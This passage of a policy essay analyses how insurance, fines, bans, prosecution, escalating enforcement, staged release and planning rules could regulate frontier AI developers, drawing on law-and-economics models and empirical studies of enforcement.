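Supporters of regulation by insurance think insurers can do much of a regulator's job. In an article for the Cato Institute, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that government regulators have no general advantage in information and aren't paid for performance. Insurers profit from judging risks well, and they can inspect their clients, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst.

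But insurance can make people less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose uninsured companies have 10 accidents a year, insured companies that nobody monitors have 15, and insured companies with monitoring have 12. The insurers' monitoring prevents three accidents, but there are still two more than without insurance.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two leading critics of regulation by insurance, think most of what insurers do only limits the extra losses that insurance itself creates. Trout agrees that the right comparison is with a world without insurance, and asks when insurers can reduce losses below what they would be in that world.

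His first condition is that companies would otherwise take too little care. They may lack the assets to pay for damage, expect a government rescue, be overconfident or race for market share. They may also neglect safety research because rivals would share the benefits. He finds several of these problems in frontier AI, and expects insurers to help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers already discourage many accidents that would hurt them, so insurers have less to add there.

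The insurer must then be able and willing to correct the problem, which depends on the client, the risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the market. Accurate premiums alone would not slow a race between developers, because each would face the same choice between speed and safety as it did under liability. Insurers can do more by funding safety research, enforcing safety codes and lobbying for stricter laws. An insurer that covers all the leading developers has no stake in which one wins. Even so, Trout expects insurers to secure a minimum level of safety rather than the ideal one. They can do little about deliberate wrongdoing, which a company can't insure against.

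Trout therefore recommends making insurance compulsory only for catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer providing it. Ideally this insurer would be a mutual, meaning that its policyholders, in this case a few major AI developers, would own it. Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund this research.

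The design answers two of the critics' points, that insurers underprice risks to win business and that they fail to cooperate on safety. A single insurer has no competitor to undercut, and it would benefit from safety research that protects all its clients. Critics also accuse insurers of helping clients meet requirements only formally or hide information. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes helped clients avoid liability, and favours no-fault rules partly because they leave less to dispute.

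Another weakness of a mutual is that the developers would own the organisation that examines them. Each would want the others to be careful, because it would share their losses. But if they all thought a disaster unlikely, they might agree on low premiums and weak conditions. The Gujarat audits are a reason to have someone other than the developers choose the mutual's examiners and repeat some of the examiners' work.

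Abraham and Schwarcz are most persuasive about companies that can pay for the harm they cause, since those companies already have a reason to be careful and insurance can weaken it. Trout's argument is stronger for companies that would escape most of the cost, because insurance can't make them much more careless about losses they would never have paid. But the insurer's money also runs out in the largest disasters, so even a well-designed mutual would have too little at stake for every worthwhile precaution to save it money.

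### Which traits weaken each sanction

| Sanction | Complexity | Novelty | Severity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer choice | Buyers can't inspect the product | Sellers have no safety record to compare | Much of the harm may fall on outsiders | No rating has an agreed basis |
| Liability | Victims struggle to show what went wrong | Courts have no settled standard of care | Harm exceeds the company's assets | Juries can't put a reliable price on a near miss |
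| Insurance | Insurers can't easily verify precautions | Insurers have no history of claims | Harm exceeds the insurer's capital | Premiums are partly guesses |

Complexity weakens customer choice the most. Large buyers can hire experts to help them understand a complex technology, but that expertise won't make them care about harm to strangers. Strict liability makes complexity less of a problem for victims because they don't have to prove that the company was careless.

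Novelty and uncertainty weaken insurance less than they weaken punitive damages, because an insurer can set a cautious price or refuse cover. With experience, insurers will price common accidents more accurately, but not catastrophes that are too rare to leave a record.

Severity is the hardest problem for both liability and insurance, because better courts and better risk models would not create the money to pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars. Compulsory insurance is most useful for harms that would bankrupt a developer but not its insurer. For larger harms, the threat of having to pay afterwards is too weak to replace the power to stop a dangerous release.

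## Fines, bans and prosecution

A government can punish a company even if no customer has left and no victim has sued, and it can order the company to stop before anyone is hurt. Officials usually have to prove something first, and the more they have to prove, the longer they take to act. Details differ between countries, but the main sanctions usually work as follows.

| Sanction | What it does | What officials must show | Speed | Who bears it |
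|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Takes money | That the company probably broke a rule | Months or years, with appeals | Mainly shareholders |
| Suspension of sale | Stops sales or use while officials investigate | Good reason to suspect a serious danger | Hours or days | The company and its customers |
| Recall | Retrieves or repairs products already sold | A dangerous defect | Weeks to start, often years to finish | The company and the products' owners |
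| Ban or loss of licence | Ends the activity | An unacceptable danger, or serious or repeated violations | Months, or less in an emergency | Owners, staff and customers |
| Prosecution | Convicts a company or a person, who may go to prison | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including knowledge or recklessness | Years | Whoever the court convicts |

The second 737 MAX crash was on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the FAA followed on 13 March, before either had established the cause. American prosecutors settled a criminal fraud charge against Boeing in January 2021, almost two years later.

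### The deterrent fine

Suppose a company cares only about money and would gain *g* by breaking a rule. If the state catches and fines violators with probability *p*, and the fine is *f*, the company expects to pay *pf*. It breaks the rule when *g* is larger than *pf*. To make the company take full account of the harm *h* that the violation does to others, the state should make the expected payment equal to the harm, which requires

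*f* = *h*/*p*.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this formula to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The economist Gary Becker made it the basis of a general theory of punishment in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). Under the formula, the fine for a violation that does $10 billion of harm and has a one-in-four chance of detection should be $40 billion. If the fine were $10 billion, the company would pay, on average, for only a quarter of the harm.

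The state can strengthen deterrence by raising either the fine, *f*, or the chance of catching an offender, *p*. Inspectors cost money and higher fines cost almost nothing, so Becker reasoned that a state could save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. In the simplest version of Polinsky and Shavell's model, the best fine equals the offender's entire wealth. They list several reasons for real fines to be lower, including that a heavier penalty can make offenders work harder to avoid detection.

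The formula allows violations whose gains exceed the harm they do. Under it, a company that would gain $12 billion by doing $10 billion of harm should go ahead and pay the fine. Some economists object to counting an offender's gains as a benefit to society. Becker's simpler answer for the worst offences was that if a type of violation always does more harm than good, and enforcement is cheap, the state should set the penalty high enough to eliminate it.

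### What a capped fine leaves profitable

Suppose the law caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover, and a company with a turnover of $20 billion commits a violation that causes $10 billion of harm. The largest possible fine is $600 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $150 million, or 1.5 per cent of the harm. The company can expect to profit from any violation that brings in more than $150 million.

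That is a small amount for a company of this size. If a new product would earn $2 billion a year, skipping the safety tests to release it a month early would bring in about $167 million. Better detection would make this violation unprofitable, but some violations would still be profitable even if the state caught every one.

| Gain from the violation | 25% chance of detection | 50% chance | Certain detection |
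|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Unprofitable | Unprofitable | Unprofitable |
| $200 million | Profitable | Unprofitable | Unprofitable |
| $500 million | Profitable | Profitable | Unprofitable |
| $1 billion | Profitable | Profitable | Profitable |

Regulators' mistakes weaken the fine further. Suppose the regulator investigates guilty and innocent companies equally often, wrongly clears 20 per cent of the guilty and wrongly fines 10 per cent of the innocent. Polinsky and Shavell show that both errors reduce deterrence, because deterrence depends on how much more a company expects to pay if it breaks the rule than if it obeys. Here that difference falls by 30 per cent, from $150 million to $105 million. Regulators are likely to make more of both errors when nobody can measure a danger well.

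A cap also removes the incentive to stop at a lesser violation. A company that already faces the maximum fine for skipping one test pays no more if it also hides the results of another. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about kidnappers, who need a reason not to kill their victims. The penalty for a lesser violation therefore has to be below the maximum.

A regulator can make the fine affordable by imposing it for the dangerous conduct, whether or not a disaster follows. If skipping a test creates a 1 in 100 chance of $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the right fine is $400 million, which is below the cap. A regulator that waited for the disaster would again need a fine of $40 billion. Fines have this important advantage over ordinary liability, which requires an injury.

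But the regulator now has to know the chance of disaster, which is as hard as it is for punitive damages. If the chance is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the fine should be $4 billion, and the cap is much too low. A fine for conduct works best where past cases show roughly how dangerous the conduct is.

### When a limit is better than a price

If regulators can't calculate the right fine, they might do better to set a limit. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares setting prices, such as fines, with setting limits. The government can decide what companies pay or earn for each unit of something and let them choose the amount, or it can decide the amount and let the cost vary. Either approach could get the same result if the government knew all the costs and benefits, so the choice matters because it doesn't.

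Weitzman's model can describe a safeguard such as security against theft. Let *q* be the amount of safety, *B*(*q*) its benefit to society and *C*(*q*) its cost to the company. The regulator charges a set price for each missing unit of safety, or requires a fixed amount. For small errors about cost, the advantage of the price over the limit is approximately

Δ ≈ σ²*B*″/(2*C*″²) + σ²/(2*C*″).

- Δ is the expected net benefit under the price minus the expected net benefit under the limit. The price is better if Δ is positive and the limit is better if it is negative.
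- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of one more unit of safety.
- *C*″ measures how fast the cost of each further unit rises. It is positive, because companies use the cheapest safeguards first.
- *B*″ measures how the benefit of each further unit changes. It is negative, because the first units prevent the most harm.

The two terms add up to σ²(*B*″ + *C*″)/(2*C*″²), so the sign of Δ depends only on *B*″ + *C*″. If damage rises steeply as safety falls, *B*″ is a large negative number and the limit is better.

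Suppose *C*″ is 1 and each unit of safety costs 2 more than the regulator expected. A company facing a price supplies 2 units less than planned, while a company facing a limit still supplies the full amount. The best amount is somewhere in between and depends on how steeply damage rises.

| Damage from missing safety | *B*″ | Best reduction in safety | Loss under the price | Loss under the limit |
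|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steeply | −4 | 0.4 units | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Rises gently | −0.25 | 1.6 units | 0.1 | 1.6 |

When damage rises steeply, the company should give up very little safety however expensive it is, but under the price it gives up far too much. When damage rises gently, under the limit the company pays for safety that isn't worth the cost. If the cost is unexpectedly low, the errors are reversed but the losses are the same size. The limit's loss minus the price's loss is −6 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, matching the formula's values of Δ when σ is 2.

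Weitzman gives the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest suppliers, but too few aircraft might turn up, with disastrous results. He thought prices could be disastrous far more often than limits.

Two of his refinements strengthen the case for limits on frontier AI. Prices have an advantage when many companies have independent costs, because the companies that can improve safety cheaply then make most of the improvements. That advantage is smaller for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers using similar methods. The case for limits is also stronger if safety is most valuable when it is most expensive, because a price lets companies cut back on safety just when it is most needed. That could happen if more capable models are both more dangerous and harder to make safe.

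A regulator can use both fines and bans. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that a price combined with upper and lower limits on quantity does better than either alone. For frontier AI, that could mean fines for lesser failures and an outright ban on releasing a model that fails certain tests.

Fines and bans correspond only loosely to Weitzman's prices and limits. His price applies to every unit, but a company pays a fine only if the state catches it, and then only up to the cap. A ban sets the amount of an activity at zero, which may be far below the best amount. A minimum safety standard is closer to the kind of limit Weitzman described.

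The most important difference is that Weitzman assumes companies obey the limit. If the only penalty for ignoring a ban is a fine of up to $600 million, the ban acts as a price, and a company that would gain enough by breaking it can pay the fine. A ban works as a limit only if the state can physically stop the activity, for example by closing a plant, or can threaten managers with a penalty they wouldn't accept for any amount of money.

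### What fines and inspections have achieved

In the deterrence formula, detection and punishment are interchangeable, since doubling either the chance of detection or the size of the fine doubles the expected fine. Studies of real companies, however, suggest that what happens after detection matters more than the number of inspections.

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution from 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills. The mills reported their own discharges every month, and 23 state and federal authorities oversaw them. In an average month, about 2 per cent of mills exceeded their discharge limits. The authorities punished few of these violations, and only eight imposed any fines for them.

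One additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds the next year and about a quarter the year after. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward conclude that fines work mainly through the regulator's reputation, because operators who see a neighbouring mill fined raise their estimate of *p* or *f*. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine.

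The weak point is that mills might have responded to fines by reporting less pollution instead of causing less. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, which would have suggested that they lied at other times. Employees could also go to prison for false reports. This comparison of reports would still miss a mill that cleaned up only for the inspector's visit.

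Inspections had disappointing results in Gujarat, where Duflo and her colleagues had run their experiment on auditors. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), they worked with the state's pollution board on a trial at 960 plants. J-PAL, the research network that took part, explains in a summary of the same title that 481 randomly chosen plants received enough extra inspections to reach the legal minimum. Each got one in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter. Officials couldn't choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

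Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and visited those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. They estimate that an inspection chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from a simulation based on the trial, so it depends on their model of how plants and officials behave. They also found that the board knew little about which plants were polluting, so even its own choices could have been much better.

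As in the auditing experiment, only extreme polluters had much to fear from the board. In the formula, *p* is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, and an inspection with no consequences hardly raises it. Company size may matter too. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that paper mills owned by larger companies responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. This is a reason to expect frontier AI developers to respond more to penalties than to inspections.

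A small fine can be worse than none. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied late pickups at ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for being more than ten minutes late. Late pickups rose to about twice their earlier rate, and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

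Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the teachers and started seeing it as a service they could buy. Or they may have worried about how the centre would react until they learned that the worst it would do was charge them 10 shekels.

The second explanation also fits the paper mills, where companies learned from a fine that the regulator was stricter than they had thought, while parents in Haifa learned that the centres were more lenient. The Haifa fines were a few shekels charged to parents, not hundreds of millions of dollars charged to companies, but the risk for a regulator is similar. With a low cap, a company knows in advance the worst that can happen. If it had been holding back out of caution or a sense of duty, it might start to see the violation as just another business cost.

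### Suspensions, recalls and bans

A ban can protect the public even if the company doesn't fear it. Polinsky and Shavell call this incapacitation. A driver who loses a licence and obeys the order can't cause an accident, even if the threat of losing it had little effect on them beforehand. The state should keep the restriction in place as long as the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Unlike the size of a fine, this decision doesn't depend on the chance of detection. The state also doesn't have to wait for a violation if it has another way of knowing that the activity is dangerous.

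Stopping a product can also cost a company far more than a fine. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding of the 737 MAX would cost it more than $18 billion. Its 2021 criminal settlement included a fine of about $244 million, along with much larger payments to airlines and a fund for victims' families.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used this power in March 1987, when it ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. There had been no accident. The reactors stayed off for about two years, and the Commission fined the company $1.25 million.

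Strict regulators don't necessarily impose the largest fines. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues ranked American agencies by the large fines they had imposed since 2000 on companies that are now in the S&P 500 stock index. The Securities and Exchange Commission ranked first, the Environmental Protection Agency was in the 98th percentile and the FDA was in the 90th. The nuclear regulator was only in the 48th, even though it was in the 97th for the number of restrictions in its rules. This may be partly because it oversees fewer big companies than the others, and it may also have less need for fines because it can shut down a reactor. Anderson-Samways and colleagues warn against treating their rankings as definitive.

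A recall is harder to enforce than a suspension because the products have already left the company. American regulators know which cars contained defective Takata airbags, and manufacturers have recalled about 67 million of the airbags since the first deaths. A decade after the main recalls began, millions of them were still in cars on the road because owners hadn't brought the cars in.

Software can be much easier to recall if its maker still controls it. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 by sending them an update. An AI developer can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not the text, code or designs that the model has already produced.

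A ban is hard to enforce once a model's weights have been copied. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it had no way of finding those on private computers. Each copy works as well as the original, and its owner can make more. A regulator can forbid companies to host or sell such a model, which may reduce casual use, but a criminal or a foreign government can ignore the order.

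Bans can also move an activity to another country. In 2021, China banned Bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, requires many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's mining fell from 44 per cent in May to zero in July. The American share rose from 17 to 35 per cent between April and August. By January 2022, China's share had risen again to about 21 per cent, apparently because miners had started working in secret.

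Large AI training runs are harder to move or hide than Bitcoin mining, but banning them could still do more harm than good. Suppose a ban ends ten projects that each carry one unit of risk, and five of them restart in a country where weaker rules double their risk. Total risk is still ten units, and the state that imposed the ban can no longer inspect any of the projects. The ban would still protect that state's residents from local dangers, but it would not reduce the risk from dangers that cross borders, such as an engineered virus.

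Users can get around bans too. Italy's data-protection authority forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for four weeks in 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people looked for tools to get around the block. The order did get OpenAI to add privacy notices and controls before returning. A short suspension with clear conditions for lifting it may therefore achieve more than a permanent ban that companies and users have strong reasons to evade.

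### Prosecuting companies and people

Prosecution threatens managers with prison, which their company can't serve for them. A company can punish employees only by cutting their pay or dismissing them, and Polinsky and Shavell note that this may not be enough to deter offenses such as bid rigging. In that case, the threat of prison can strengthen deterrence even if the company could afford the fine. Trout suspects that AI executives would not act very differently if their companies had more money at stake, but the threat of prison could also influence them.

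Becker preferred fines wherever they are feasible because they transfer money to the state, whereas prison costs the state money and wastes the prisoner's time. His argument is weakest for harms that no fine can cover. Polinsky and Shavell agree that the state should first use fines as much as possible, but they accept adding prison when offenders can't pay enough.

Criminal courts require more proof than regulators do, and that proof is hard to gather when a product is complex. A prosecutor usually has to show that a particular person knew about a danger or recklessly ignored it, but dozens of engineers may each have known only part of what went wrong. After the 737 MAX crashes, American prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, who had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft. They accused him of misleading the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted him in March 2022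 after deliberating for less than two hours, although Boeing had already admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency.

Legislators can lower this barrier by making executives answerable for what happens under their authority. American food and drug law already does so for minor offences. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, though he had delegated sanitation to others. His fine was $250. Imposing long prison sentences without proof of knowledge would be much harder to justify, especially when experts on the technology disagree about what counts as reasonable care.

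Convicting a company is easier in some ways, but the punishment can fall on people who did nothing wrong. In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing the investigation into its client Enron. The firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, stopped auditing public companies within months. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

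The threat of prosecution also affects what people are willing to tell a regulator. After Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a near-collision at Amsterdam's airport in 1998, controllers filed about half as many incident reports, according to Sidney Dekker's *Just Culture* (2007). In 2001, Denmark instead promised controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for honest reports, and made failing to report an offence. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Denmark's air navigation service wrote in 2003 that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase came from controllers reporting mistakes they would previously have kept to themselves.

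Companies can react the same way. Polinsky and Shavell cite the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's argument that a company may avoid monitoring its staff if finding a violation makes it liable. A company that expected each discovery to lead to criminal charges would be reluctant to search its records as thoroughly as Anthropic did after its security incidents.

The remedy is to set the fine for reporting a violation below the expected fine for hiding it. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a violator faces a $1,000 fine and a 10 per cent chance of detection, so the expected fine is $100. If the state charges $99 to those who report themselves, violators will come forward and deterrence will hardly change. The state will also learn about a leak in time to contain it. For the company with the $600 million maximum fine, the fine for a self-reported violation would have to be slightly less than $150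 million.

Applying this to prison is harder, because many people would rather take a small chance of a long sentence than a certainty of a short one. The Danish solution is more practical. Prosecutors can overlook honest mistakes that people report promptly, and concentrate on lying to examiners, destroying records and punishing employees who speak up. These offences are also easier to prove than recklessness about an uncertain danger, because an email ordering staff to delete a test result is evidence even if experts disagree about what the test measured.

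### Escalating from persuasion to closure

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend that a regulator start with persuasion. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then seeks a criminal penalty, then suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. They draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom and very few should reach the top.

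They argue that companies break rules for different reasons. Some don't understand the rule or have made a mistake, and punishing them makes them resentful and less cooperative. Others will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion. A regulator that starts gently and becomes stricter when a company doesn't cooperate finds out which kind it is dealing with. Persuasion works better when everyone knows that the regulator can close the company down.

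Economic analysis of repeat offences gives some support to escalating penalties. According to Polinsky and Shavell, heavier penalties for repeat offenders make sense when ordinary penalties deter too little. A first conviction is then worse for the offender because it raises the penalty for the next one, and a record of violations helps to identify those who need stronger deterrence.

The lower steps of the enforcement pyramid have little effect without the upper ones. In the paper mills, formal warnings without fines had no detectable effect. In *New rules?*, Davies and Smakman (2024) studied British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions and concluded that voluntary schemes can't replace regulators with real enforcement powers. Where AI developers need no licence, regulators also can't revoke one, which is the sanction at the top of the pyramid.

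Escalating penalties rely on the regulator getting another chance. Suppose a regulator raises the penalty one step after each violation and suspends the licence after the fifth. If each violation has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that one has happened by then is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Suspending the licence after the first violation would reduce this to 5 per cent. Only an approval requirement or some other check beforehand could reduce it further.

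In *Restorative Justice and Responsive Regulation* (2002), Braithwaite kept the presumption in favour of dialogue even for nuclear safety violations that put thousands of lives at risk, though he allowed regulators to override it for compelling reasons. He has a point, because the people who run a dangerous plant usually know best how to make it safe, and they explain more to a regulator they trust. But the regulator can suspend the activity first and then talk to them. At Peach Bottom, the reactors were off while the company replaced managers and retrained operators.

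The regulator should choose its first response based on the harm the next violation could do. It can start with a phone call for a late report or an incomplete record, and the company's reaction helps show how it will treat more serious rules. Releasing a model that failed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons should lead to an immediate suspension. Stopping examiners from running such a test should have the same consequence, because otherwise a company could avoid suspension by preventing the test.

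The threat of suspension also has to be credible. If hospitals, banks and government departments all depend on one developer's models, a regulator will hesitate to suspend those models, and the developer will know it. A threat to block the next model is more credible because nobody depends on it yet. A regulator can also require large customers to keep a substitute ready, so that suspending a model already in use doesn't shut down the services built on it.

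## Monitoring after release and revising the rules

A regulator can suspend or change a product most easily before people depend on it, but that is also when it knows least about the product and can't yet tell which changes are worth making. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time a technology's harms are clear, businesses and customers have organised themselves around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge used the example of the car, noting that a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. When congestion and exhaust fumes became serious, people had already built cities that depended on driving.

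Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to keep looking for signs that they had been wrong, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem of controlling new technologies. Staged release keeps a decision reversible for longer. Incident reporting reveals mistakes sooner, and scheduled review requires officials to reconsider decisions they might otherwise leave alone.

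### Staged release and scheduled review

In a staged release, a company lets a small group use a product first and admits more people only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a product seriously injures 1 in 5,000 users. If 10 million people get it at once, it will injure about 2,000 of them. If the company instead gives it to 1,000 people, then 10,000, then 100,000 and finally 10 million, it can stop after any stage in which an injury occurs. The chance of an injury is only 18 per cent in the first stage, but it is 86 per cent in the second, and an injury is almost certain in the third. On average, the product injures about four people before the company stops.

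Staged release works only for harm that appears quickly. A cancer that takes 20 years to develop would go undetected at every stage of the release. The company must also be able to withdraw the product. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers gained nine months to study the smaller versions. But OpenAI published the weights each time, so it couldn't have withdrawn any version after releasing it.

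Scheduled review helps with harms that take longer to appear. The European Union approves a new pesticide ingredient for at most ten years, after which the manufacturer has to apply again with up-to-date evidence. In 2019 the EU refused to renew its approval of chlorothalonil, a fungicide farmers had used since the 1960s, partly because its breakdown products could contaminate groundwater. The expiry date kept the burden of proof on the manufacturers, whereas officials would have had to build a case for a ban if the approval had been permanent.

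EU pesticide reviews often run late, and the EU then extends the old approval. In 2022 it gave the weedkiller glyphosate an extra year because officials hadn't finished assessing it. Ten years between reviews would also be far too long for AI. A review of AI rules could instead start automatically when something important changes, such as when a developer trains a much more capable model or reports a serious incident.

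### Rules for methods, results and plans

How quickly a rule goes out of date depends partly on what it requires. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares rules that prescribe a method, rules that set a result, and rules that require companies to plan how to control their own risks. A meat-processing plant, for example, could face any of the three.

| Rule | Example for a meat plant | Suits | Main weakness |
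|---|---|---|---|
| Method ("technology-based") | Cook every batch to a set temperature | Similar companies with stable technology | Discourages better methods |
| Result ("performance-based") | Keep salmonella in the finished meat below a set level | Results that officials can measure cheaply | Officials can't enforce what they can't measure |
| Plan ("management-based") | Work out where contamination could enter, control those points and keep records | Varied or fast-changing companies whose results are hard to measure | Officials struggle to judge whether a plan is good |

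For decades, the US government relied on inspectors who looked at and smelled carcasses, but this doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but the results can arrive after perishable meat has left the plant. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture therefore began requiring each meat and poultry plant to list the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and record what it does when a reading exceeds the limit. The department kept some bacterial limits as a supplement.

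Rules that set a result let companies innovate, but they can fail when the innovation is too new for anyone to check. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) describes how New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with performance requirements. Builders adopted cheaper materials, and neither they nor the inspectors had enough experience to know whether these would keep water out. The materials let water in, and thousands of homes were at risk of collapse.

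Even a rule that sets a measurable target may need revising. American fuel-economy rules required new cars to reach 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, and the government then left the requirements largely unchanged until the 2000s. Carmakers kept making engines more efficient but used the gains for power and acceleration. They also designed large vehicles to count as light trucks, which had a more lenient standard.

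A regulator can't enforce a result when there is no agreed way to measure the danger. It can prescribe a method only if it knows one that works and expects it to keep working. Without such a measure or method, it can still require companies to plan, and Coglianese and Lazer think the case for planning rules is strongest in this situation. Coglianese and Crum (2025) make this argument for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*, where they consider fixed barriers unrealistic for the technology.

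A regulator can combine different types of rule for one technology. For frontier AI, it could prescribe basic security measures against the theft of model weights, since security experts largely agree on what those are. It could set deadlines for reporting incidents, since anyone can check whether a deadline was met. Nobody can yet measure well whether a model has hidden aims, so for that danger the regulator could require a plan from the developer and examine the reasoning behind it.

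### Why a company may avoid looking for risks

Planning can reveal problems that are expensive to fix, and a company may prefer not to know about them. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions. The company first decides whether to spend *C* on planning, then whether to carry out the plan, which brings a gain or loss of *M*. It expects a penalty of *P*₁ if it doesn't plan and *P*₂ if it plans but doesn't act. It follows that the company will carry out its plan if *M* > −*P*₂, and will plan in the first place if

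E[max(*M*, −*P*₂)] − *C* > −*P*₁.

In their example, planning has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a way to save $1 million, so it is worth $100,000 to the company. Suppose it also has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a $2 million safety measure that the regulator would force the company to adopt. Planning is then worth −$100,000, and a company that would have planned voluntarily stops doing so. If planning costs $50,000, the expected penalty for not planning has to exceed $150,000 for the company to plan.

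The same applies to an AI developer deciding whether to test for dangerous abilities. A law that required developers to fix every danger they found, but didn't require them to look for dangers, would reward those that looked less. The regulator also needs to see how thoroughly a developer searched, because a developer can meet a duty to plan by looking only where it expects to find nothing.

### Whether planning rules reduce harm

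The best evidence comes from rules on toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their processes and set goals for reducing pollution, though some of these states didn't require factories to carry out the plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those under these rules with the rest. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

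*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* found a difference of about 30 per cent between factories under the rules and factories elsewhere, but it had disappeared after six years. Factories under the rules may have run out of cheap improvements or treated later plans as a formality. Factories elsewhere may also have caught up, in which case the rules made the improvement happen sooner.

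Another difficulty is that factories report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Bennear's finding on activities that reduce pollution at source makes it less likely that the whole effect was a change in reporting, but companies report those activities themselves too.

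After the meat and poultry rules took effect, the share of samples with salmonella fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. This before-and-after comparison doesn't establish that the rules caused the fall, because contamination and illness can change for reasons unrelated to a new rule, as the dispute over Los Angeles restaurant grades showed.

Many of the plants' plans were poor. When the Department of Agriculture examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and 42 of those had not fully analyzed their hazards. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could check only whether staff followed the plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans.

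Offshore oil companies' spill response plans are a notorious example of planning treated as paperwork. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which the US government had approved, listed walruses among the local wildlife, although walruses live in the Arctic. It also named as an expert contact a scientist who had been dead for several years. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, members of Congress found that several other oil companies had submitted nearly identical plans, some of which also listed walruses.

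American regulators responded by requiring more planning, but they also added independent audits and gave every worker the authority to stop dangerous work. These additions address the right weakness, because a planning rule can be useful without an agreed measure of danger only if someone with enough expertise reads the plan and checks whether the company follows it. An AI regulator would need such experts too, because without them it would mostly collect documents.

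### What monitoring finds after approval

Even a demanding approval process misses dangers. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. The agency later took significant action over the safety of 71 of them (32 per cent). The 123 actions were 3 withdrawals, 59 public safety announcements and 61 new "boxed" warnings, the strongest kind the FDA puts on a label. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

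The FDA was not necessarily wrong to approve that third of the drugs. The trials were too small to reveal every rare problem, and nearly all of these drugs stayed on sale, with better information about who should avoid them. Safety actions were about twice as frequent for drugs that the FDA had approved through its accelerated route, which accepts indirect evidence of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. A regulator that approves products on weaker evidence therefore needs better monitoring afterwards.

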